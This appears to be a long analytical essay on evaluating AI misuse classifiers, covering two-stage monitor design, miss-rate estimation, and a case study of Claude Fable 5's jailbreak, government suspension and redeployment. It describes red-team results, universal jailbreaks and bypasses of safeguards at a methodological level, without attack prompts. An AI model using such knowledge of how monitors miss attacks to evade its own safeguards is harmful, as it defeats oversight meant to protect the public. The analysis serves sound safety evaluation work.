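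A silent run, in which the classifier flags requests but blocks none, also can't show how people respond to refusals. Once blocking begins, some legitimate users will rephrase their question and trigger the classifier again, others will give up, and attackers will adapt.

### A cheap screen followed by a careful check

The production system has a low cost because it uses two stages. The first stage can over-flag because a false alarm there only sends the exchange to the second stage and doesn't reach the user.

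Let *f*₁ be the share of legitimate requests that the first stage passes on, and *f*₂ the share of those that the second stage then blocks. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the corresponding shares for misuse. For the whole system,

*f* = *f*₁*f*₂ and *t* = *t*₁*t*₂.

In Anthropic's silent run, the first stage escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic and the system flagged 0.05 percent, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

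Using the second stage only on escalated exchanges can save a lot of compute. In an earlier version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. The average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what the second stage would have used on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77 percent of the total. The linear probe in the production system uses almost no compute, so the average falls to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure.

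The weakness of the design is that the first stage limits the product *t*₁*t*₂. If it passes on only 90 percent of misuse, the system can't catch more than 90 percent, however good the second stage is. The researchers could measure the escalation rate on live traffic but had no such measurement of *t*₁. For the earlier version, they set the first-stage threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. Its ability to pass on misuse was therefore tuned to attacks that Anthropic already knew about.

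### How OpenAI measures its monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar system for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier first flags conversations on these subjects. For flagged conversations, a model trained to reason about the safety policy then classifies the answer by threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The first stage is designed to flag harmless conversations too, such as a student's cell biology homework, because they are on the same subjects.

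OpenAI tested the whole system on a deliberately difficult set of examples, validated by specialists and by its own staff. Some were borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from production traffic. Others came from its investigations team, and synthetic examples covered behaviour that OpenAI had not observed in production. The card reports recall, the share of these examples that the system flagged:

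| Subject | Prompt | Generated answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall miss rates are therefore 5.2 percent for biology and 19.4 percent for cybersecurity. If "overall" means that the system flagged the prompt, the answer or both, and all three columns use the same examples, the prompt and answer checks miss many of the same examples. If their errors were independent, together they would have missed only about 1.3 percent of the biology examples and 5 percent of the cybersecurity ones. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

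These rates may be higher or lower than the rates for real misuse. Borderline cases are harder than blatant ones, which would make recall look worse than it is in practice. But someone or something had already noticed the production cases and the investigators' conversations, and misuse that escaped notice may be harder to detect. The synthetic examples have the usual problem that their writers had to imagine the misuse.

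The table has no false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate precision or tell how much of the recall comes from a low threshold. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that they can cause friction for benign users. Without the false-alarm rates before and after, readers can't tell how much of this increase comes from better detection rather than stricter blocking.

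OpenAI does also use representative traffic, but to measure the model without its monitors. It takes real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaces the last answer with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and has an automated labeller look for disallowed content. For example, OpenAI used this method to forecast about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns. When it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, the results differed from that model's actual production rates by a median factor of 1.2.

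Because misuse is rare, even a few labelling errors can distort its measured rate. If the labeller wrongly flagged 5 harmless turns in 100,000, more than half of a measured rate of 8.6 per 100,000 could be error. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and it compares one simulation with another so that errors common to both largely cancel out. The comparison between models is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone. The conversations also come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and careful people who intend misuse have an obvious reason to opt out.

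OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage monitor and mixture of test examples for the next generation. It also reports a SecureBio test that used the BioTIER questions to measure both kinds of error. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of benign requests, down from 99 percent. These results cover the model and its monitors together, so they aren't comparable with the monitor's recall.

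Astra's configuration is better by Youden's *J*, at 78 points compared with 65, but the comparison can reverse when misuse is rare. A refusal multiplies the odds of misuse by about 18 for Astra (82.9/4.7) and by about 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol (66.2/1.0). If these rates held in real traffic, a refusal by Astra would be much weaker evidence of misuse, even though Astra stops more of it. They probably don't, because BioTIER's benign questions are all about biology and most users ask about something else. The published BioTIER set also has only 144 benign questions, far too few to measure a false-alarm rate near 0.05 percent.

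### Misses that nobody labels

False alarms are fairly easy to find in live traffic, because the operator can read the short list of blocked requests and people complain when the gate refuses legitimate work. Misses are harder to find, because a missed request looks like the rest of the 999,500 in a million that the gate let through, and the user who got the forbidden answer won't report it. Running the gate silently for a month can therefore measure the refusal rate very precisely but leave the miss rate almost unknown.

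Reading a random sample of the passed requests is the most direct remedy, but the sample must be enormous. If misuse makes up ten requests in a million and the gate catches 95 percent of it, reviewers would have to read 2 million passed requests to find one miss on average. If they read 600,000 and found none, then by the rule of three up to 5 misses per million could still be getting through, which is half of all the misuse. Reviewers could also fail to recognise misuse, because some of it consists of requests that look ordinary.

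Reviewers can find misses faster by concentrating on requests that the gate almost blocked. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, about 55,000 requests per million reach the second stage, and nearly all of them pass. If every miss were among these, reviewers who read only these requests would find misses about 18 times as often as by reading at random. But they would overlook any misuse in requests that never reached the second stage, so they would still need to sample those. If they read one in 1,000 of them, each miss they found would count as 1,000 in the estimate, so a single miss could change it greatly.

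A second classifier could help choose what to read, especially if it works differently from the gate. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of a linear probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. A probe may therefore be better than a second separate classifier at finding the first one's misses. Misuse that both score as harmless would still be missed.

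Operators can also plant test requests by sending known harmful prompts through the live service from ordinary-looking accounts. They know the right answer for each one, so 50 misses in 1,000 independent test requests would give a miss rate of 5 percent for prompts of that kind. Because these requests go through the same system that users do, they can expose faults such as a filter that somebody has accidentally switched off. Repeating them every week would reveal changes like those Marshall and colleagues found when they reran BioTIER. Mixing some into the reviewers' pile would measure how often reviewers recognise misuse. But planted requests are still simulated prompts, so they don't reveal a type of misuse that the operator hasn't thought of.

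Operators can get evidence closer to real misuse by investigating accounts later. Once an operator establishes that an account was misusing the model, it can review the account's history and count the harmful requests that the gate let through. OpenAI used this kind of evidence when it included conversations from its investigations team in the monitor's test set.

The estimated miss rate will be too low if investigators find accounts through the gate's own flags. Suppose 100 accounts send two harmful requests each, and the gate misses half of these requests at random. On average, it misses both requests from 25 of the accounts, so nobody investigates those. The other 75 accounts sent 150 harmful requests, of which the gate missed 50. Investigators would calculate a miss rate of 33 percent when the true rate is 50 percent.

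This bias is a concern for systems like OpenAI's. OpenAI says that accounts may get a deeper review after reaching risk thresholds in its monitoring systems, but an account whose requests are all classified as harmless may never reach those thresholds. Cases that begin with a victim's report or a tip from another company can come to light even if the classifier flagged nothing. The share of harmful requests that passed the classifier in those cases is therefore a better estimate of the miss rate, though it covers only misuse that someone outside the company eventually detected.

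## Claude Fable 5: the pre-release tests and what followed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with detailed results from tests of the classifiers that guard it. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after learning of a reported bypass. Readers can therefore compare what Anthropic knew before release with what happened afterwards.

### One model in two forms

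Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software could use it. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI models, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage cyber gate like the company's earlier production system. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model checks what the probe flags. When the gate blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have set up the same fallback.

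Because of the fallback, a false alarm usually gives the user a worse answer instead of none. A correct block still leaves an attacker with whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, so the gate restricts access only to the extra capability of the stronger model. That difference varies greatly by task. In 250 attempts to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8 percent of the time. On a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent. A bypass that unlocked only the second kind of task would give an attacker little more help than Opus 4.8 could.

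### The evidence at launch

Anthropic first tested whether the gate flags undisguised cyberattack work. On ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the gate flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Because the runs are repeated attempts at the same 41 vulnerabilities in one piece of software, they amount to far fewer than 410 independent trials.

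The other tests involved people or programs trying to get past the gate:

| Test | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, none successful |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5.4% of tasks, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8 |
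| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5 | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, some steps of longer tasks after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Inconsistent blocking of marginal dual-use requests, no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | No harmful single question answered, with or without 30 public jailbreaks |

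In its launch post, Anthropic cited over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. Participants made nearly all of those attempts against Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The second-stage classifier was the same, but a probe depends on the activations of the model it reads, so the bounty used a different probe trained on the same data. Anthropic lists this among its caveats. Participants also couldn't access the model programmatically, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

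The automated attacker could do that. It was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and it had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a task. SC Media gives the exact success rates of 5.4 and 56.6 percent, which the system card rounds. Anthropic called the tasks "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage", since some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. This could bias the result in either direction. A short, ordinary-looking task gives the gate less to detect, so 5.4 percent may overstate the success rate for a complex attack. But simple tasks are also weak evidence of how a skilled person would approach a complex attack. The tenfold difference between the two models is better evidence than either rate alone, because both were tested on the same tasks.

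AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. The partner used a fixed list of public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single questions. AISI's experts adapted their approach and got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. Anyone who had relied on the partner's result would have badly misjudged how well the safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker.

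AISI was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned that its results were interim and that the time it had taken did not measure the gate's relative robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but possible, and said it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

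### From release to suspension and return

Claims that people had got past the gate appeared within days. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a short blog post, treated the restriction on cyberattacks as already bypassed. According to Kovacs, an editor at the trade site SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and disputed them, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. When a gate reroutes requests to another model, a tester has to establish which model wrote an answer before counting it as a miss.

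The report that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

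The order was an access-control rule based on who the user was instead of what the user asked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier.

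### Two readings of the bypass

Anthropic believed that a narrow bypass had exposed routine defensive work. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to all frontier developers.

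The government's view is known mainly through Anthropic, which says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. There is a reasonable argument for acting on that belief. Anthropic had relied on the gate to justify giving the public a model with such strong cyber abilities, and evidence of a bypass had reached officials within three days of release. A bypass demonstrated on minor vulnerabilities might also work on serious ones, and officials could not rule this out until someone investigated.

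Both sides have a point, because the gate could fail without causing harm. At launch, Anthropic said its cyber blocks covered dual-use activities, so by that description the gate missed something it was supposed to stop. But under the four categories of cyber use that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is low-risk, so the miss was minor.

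The comparison with other models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked. Trying the bypass on tasks where Mythos 5 far outperforms Opus 4.8, such as the Firefox exploits, would test that more directly. After two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On the published evidence, the gate failed, but Anthropic has the better case on how much harm the failure could have done.

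### How a safety margin absorbs a small bypass

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor relies on the gate's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose.

Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, clearly harmful requests score at least 0.8, and the gate blocks everything above 0.5. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2, a borderline request that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and gets through. Clearly harmful requests still score at least 0.6, so the gate blocks them.

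If a jailbreak lowers scores by 0.4, the same harmful request also gets through. The margin therefore protects against jailbreaks that lower scores a little, but it doesn't guarantee protection against one that makes a seriously harmful request look ordinary. The example assumes a jailbreak affects all requests equally, but a real one may disguise one kind of harmful request very well and do nothing for others.

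A wide margin means that the classifiers also trigger on ordinary users' requests. In Anthropic's early data, they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05 percent of queries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, but a gap this large suggests that Fable 5's classifiers affected far more legitimate users.

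### Which tests had predicted the trouble

The most useful warnings from the tests showed roughly where the classifier was weak, but Anthropic judged that weakness there mattered little. ALICE found that the classifier blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently, and both successful jailbreaks in the public bounty were on the simpler, more dual-use tasks. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the automated attacker's remaining successes and did not think they indicated a significant weakness. Amazon's researchers then got past the classifier with similarly borderline requests.

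Testing before the launch found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and on 30 June Anthropic said that still nobody had found one. Expert testing had continued, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days by then, so this adds little to the pre-launch evidence.

None of the tests predicted the suspension. They measured how often attacks succeeded or how long they took to succeed, but officials ordered the suspension because of a single report. With enough users, someone is likely to find even a bypass that very few people could find. Anthropic had said at launch that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so the discovery of one was unsurprising. How officials would respond was uncertain, and developers and governments had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak's severity.

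### What 99 percent on a known technique means

After the suspension, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) correctly applies the figure to that one technique, but readers could easily mistake it for the gate's overall detection rate.

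Let *w* be the share of future attacks that use the reported technique, and let *u* be the share of all other attacks that the gate blocks. The overall detection rate is then about

0.99*w* + *u*(1 − *w*).

If half of all attacks use the known technique, and the gate blocks 99 percent of those and 60 percent of the others, it blocks about 80 percent overall. Once attackers learn that the technique no longer works, most of them will stop using it. If it then makes up only 1 percent of attacks, the overall rate falls to about 60 percent, even though the gate hasn't changed. A more effective fix leads attackers to abandon the technique sooner, so the 99 percent figure stops mattering sooner, and the test behind that figure doesn't measure *u*.

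A jailbreak detector can perform far worse on new attacks than on known ones, as Piet and colleagues found with theirs. Fable 5's new classifier may do better on close variants of Amazon's technique. It flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which suggests it reacts to something broader than the exact prompts in the report. But Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate for variants.

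The figure still supports the narrower claim that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, so people who copy the technique will rarely succeed.

### Fewer blocks on biology

At launch, Fable 5's classifier rerouted almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules.

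The 85 percent drop in biology fallbacks implies that at most about 15 percent of the old fallbacks were requests Anthropic wanted to block, assuming that the new classifier correctly allows the requests it no longer reroutes and that the mix of requests was the same. The old classifier had rerouted medical questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, along with virology requests.

The drop in fallbacks shows much less about misuse. Raising the threshold would also reduce fallbacks, so the size of the drop doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate for either version. The fallback model for biology had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. A correct block in August therefore left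 the user with a different model than in June, which a count of blocks doesn't show.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so professionals still could not use the model for biology research or drug development. Anthropic planned to serve them through verified access.

### Fable 5.1 and a new definition of a miss

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, again with a Mythos twin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model's gate lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which tends to help defenders. The gate still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The September policy therefore permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. A tester who reused June's labels would count these answers as misses, even though the gate was following its new policy.

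The change affected outside testing immediately. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 files of vulnerable code. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them, which the policy allows. It did not get any working exploits. In a separate test, it got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

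Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the new gate and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work and that the other 10 consisted of requests its policy allows individually. Four of those 10 sessions ended in a working exploit, with a second, less capable model supplying critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, allowing these requests gave an attacker little extra help, but this is an expectation, not a reported measurement. The sessions also show that requests can each comply with the policy and still contribute to an exploit.

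Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's internal set of harmful cyber examples, so that test can no longer show an improvement. Anthropic also changed the automated attacker's test, removing two tasks, adding seven and running each model eight times. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5, but because the test changed, the new results can't be compared with June's 5.4 percent.

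Anthropic also changed how it described the remaining risk. In June, it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either version, and gave the example of one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not count as critical, so the September statement rules out less.

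Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than on Opus 5. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the difference between their scores on harmless work roughly measures how much the gate lowers performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out such a comparison in Anthropic's own results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

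### Fable 5.2 and wider verified access

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November and keeps the same arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Mythos differs from it only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes.

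In June, a security professional outside the small group of Mythos partners could do little about a false alarm but rephrase the request or accept the weaker model. Verification gives such users another option and reduces the pressure to loosen the classifiers for the public. But attacks on Fable's classifiers don't test how well Anthropic vets applicants or applicants protect their accounts.

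## From blocked requests to prevented harm

A classifier prevents harm only if less harm happens with it than would have happened without it. An operator can count the requests the classifier blocked, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done if it had allowed those requests.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) evaluates models, it similarly compares what bad actors could do with a model to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. For an access-control classifier, the comparison is between a model with the classifier and the same model without it, with every other tool available in both cases.

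### Why a 90 percent block rate can mean a 45 percent reduction

Suppose 1,000 people try to cause harm with a model's help, and 10 percent of them would succeed if the model had no gate. The gate stops 90 percent of those who would have succeeded, but half of the people it stops get equally good help elsewhere.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed with the model's help | 100 | 10 |
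| Stopped, but succeed with other help | 0 | 45 |
| Total successes | 100 | 55 |

Success falls from 10 to 5.5 percent, a reduction of 45 percent, not 90. In general, if the gate stops a share *g* of the attackers who would have succeeded, and a share *d* of those get equal help elsewhere, the reduction is

*g*(1 − *d*).

Raising *g* from 90 to 99 percent would increase the reduction only from 45 to 49.5 percent. Lowering *d* from 50 to 25 percent, with *g* still at 90 percent, would increase it to 67.5 percent, but *d* mostly depends on what other tools are available, which the operator of one gate doesn't control.

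The number of people blocked is an even worse guide to prevented harm. If the gate also stops 90 percent of the 900 people who would have failed anyway, the operator will record 900 blocked attackers but will have prevented 45 successful attacks, or one for every 20 people blocked.

Whether the outcome looks good also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 4 percent of the attackers would have succeeded if the company had never released the model. The gate prevents 45 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded without it, but releasing the guarded model still raises the success rate from 4 to 5.5 percent, an increase of more than a third.

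### Displacement, deterrence and delay

Threat reports document cases of people taking a refused request to another company's model, but they don't show how many people do this. The company that refused the request usually can't tell whether the person went to a competitor or gave up.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how novices use several models. Its 57 participants worked on hard biology problems at a computer, using either the internet alone or the internet and models from several companies. Of those with models, 89.6 percent gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The abstract makes the stronger claim that they "reported little difficulty". The researchers mostly analysed free-text answers, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it could count as having had no difficulty.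 No group used the same models without safeguards, so the study can't show how much the safeguards reduced the help people got.

Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals may send determined users elsewhere, and that plausible but wrong answers could deter them better. Their study didn't randomly assign people to receive refusals or wrong answers. Misleading answers would also be dangerous when the classifier flags a legitimate request by mistake. A vaccine researcher can look for another source after a refusal, but may act on a convincing wrong answer.

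Displacement also makes the effect of one gate depend on other companies' gates. Suppose three models would each give attackers all the help they need. A gate on only one of them prevents nothing, because attackers can use the other two. If all three have gates that independently stop 90 percent of attackers, about 27 percent of attackers still get help from at least one model, so the gates together prevent about 73 percent of the successes. A jailbreak that works on all three models would make the percentage prevented much lower.

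Deterrence adds to the harm the gate prevents, but block counts miss it too, because people who never send a request leave no record. If the gate leads 200 of the 1,000 attackers to abandon the whole project before sending a request, successes fall from 55 to 44 and the total reduction rises from 45 to 56 percent.

A gate can also delay an attack without stopping it. Delay prevents harm if the attacker gives up or gets caught in the meantime, or if somebody fixes the weakness the attacker meant to use. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that one of these happens, a three-month delay prevents about 27 percent of attacks, while a delay of a few hours prevents almost none.

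### Harms that need several steps

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI relies on safeguards to slow attackers down and make severe harm more difficult to cause. It says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards once still faces more barriers. In biology, it expects attackers to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and is less concerned about a single answer that slips through. In cybersecurity, it expects an attack to take dozens to hundreds of turns, and says that the effort required rises exponentially if each turn needs a separate jailbreak.

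Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of steps depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack has 10 steps, and each try at a step has a 50 percent chance of getting past the gate. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, the attack takes 20 tries on average, and twice as many steps would take twice as many tries. If every block sends the attacker back to the beginning, the attack takes 2,046 tries on average, and each extra step roughly doubles the number. The exponential argument therefore holds only if a block sets the attacker back, for example through the loss of an account with all the work in it. OpenAI does suspend or ban accounts in higher-concern cases, but an attacker who saves each answer elsewhere can continue from the same step with a new account.

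The argument also assumes that one jailbreak doesn't work at every step. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing it had done by the launch of GPT-5.6. Some of them worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

Some steps toward causing harm don't involve the model. If an attacker would have failed later in the laboratory, blocking an earlier question prevented no harm, so the same classifier can have a large effect on one kind of misuse and almost none on another.

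### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case has to turn these considerations into a claim that somebody can check. The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep people out, those that stop users from getting harmful help, and those that maintain the other two over time.
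3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties collecting or reviewing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The last step is the hardest, because the developer needs a way to decide how much resistance is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to do this, because the developer can compare the estimated risk with a threshold set in advance.

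Clymer and colleagues start with a threat model in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Experts write requests that such a person would make. Red-teamers then try to get answers, which graders score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). This produces a curve for each red-teamer relating hours spent to requests answered.

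The next step estimates what this costs an attacker. Suppose a novice with the unguarded model would make *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

Expected harm per year is then the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success. The average covers attackers who would give up after different lengths of time. The developer calculates this for the guarded model, subtracts the expected harm with no model at all, and compares the difference with the threshold. (For the case with no model, the printed formula uses the unguarded model's curve, apparently by mistake.)

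The same red-team result can lead to very different estimates of risk. Suppose a project needs 300 requests, which take 30 days at 10 a day without safeguards, and red-teaming suggests that the safeguards would add 60 days. Attackers have a 10 percent chance of success if they complete every request and none otherwise. Suppose also that 40 of 100 attackers would persist for 30 days. If only 10 would persist for 90 days, the safeguards reduce expected successes from 4 to 1, or by 75 percent. If 30 would, expected successes fall from 4 to 3, or by 25 percent. No test of the safeguards can determine which figure is right, because that depends on how long real attackers would persist.

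Most of the other inputs also come from expert judgement:

| Step | Input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who attacks, by which route, with which requests | Judged |
| Red-team effort | Time needed to get requests answered | Measured, then extrapolated |
| Red-team effort | Time lost to account bans | Measured, with a judged allowance for illegal methods |
| Cost to attackers | Requests per day, and chance of success with the unguarded model | Judged from capability tests |
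| Estimated risk | Chance of success with no model | Judged |
| Estimated risk | Number of attempts, persistence and damage | Judged |
| Response after deployment | New jailbreaks and the time they take to find | Measured |
| Response after deployment | Whether the developer will act in time | Judged from its policies |

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. Two of the assumptions probably overstate it already. The model holds the number of attempts fixed, which leaves out deterrence, and it includes the time attackers lose to safeguards but not their risk of arrest.

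The treatment of displacement errs in the other direction. In the risk model, attackers keep sending the same requests in the same order, however long the safeguards delay them. Under this assumption, very strong safeguards would give attackers a lower chance of success than if the AI model didn't exist, because they would waste months on it instead of using another tool. A cautious developer would not let the estimated chance of success fall below what it would be without the AI model.

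Because the developer promises to keep testing after release and to respond in time, the argument depends much less on the first test. But attackers keep any answers they saved before the developer restricts access, so a quick response protects best against projects that need the model's help for a long time.

### A severity scale that moves with other tools

A developer that finds a jailbreak also has to decide how urgent it is. The dispute over Fable 5's suspension was partly about this, and Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when the model returned. It has four axes:

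- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals one very dangerous flaw in widely used software. The sum could understate how serious such a case is, because a secret jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero for both breadth and discoverability.

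Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, at one end of the scale, and a jailbreak that produces an ordinary database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0, at the other.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to explain why the same output from a jailbroken model can be a large capability gain at one date and no gain at another. Finding the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been a large gain. Finding it today is no gain, because every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak is CJS-0. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the related point that thresholds for cyber risk are hard to set because today's advanced capability may become routine defensive practice.

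Judging capability gain therefore means judging displacement. When the gain is zero, attackers can get equal help elsewhere, so *d* is 1 and blocking the request prevents nothing. Capability gain is a better measure of harm than whether the gate followed its policy, but a company's jailbreaks can become less severe without any improvement in its gate if equal help becomes available elsewhere. The measure also repeats the problem of the three models. If all three have jailbreaks that unlock the same capability, each company can point to the other two and report no capability gain, even though fixing the jailbreaks in all three would prevent a great deal of harm.

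An outside assessor could consider the models together. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US agencies reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and match the response to the severity. The four axes of its own scale are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the elicited content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working through a long task, which matters for harms that take many steps. Both scales require judgement, but an agency has less reason than the developer to prefer a low score.

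### Studies of people with and without the model

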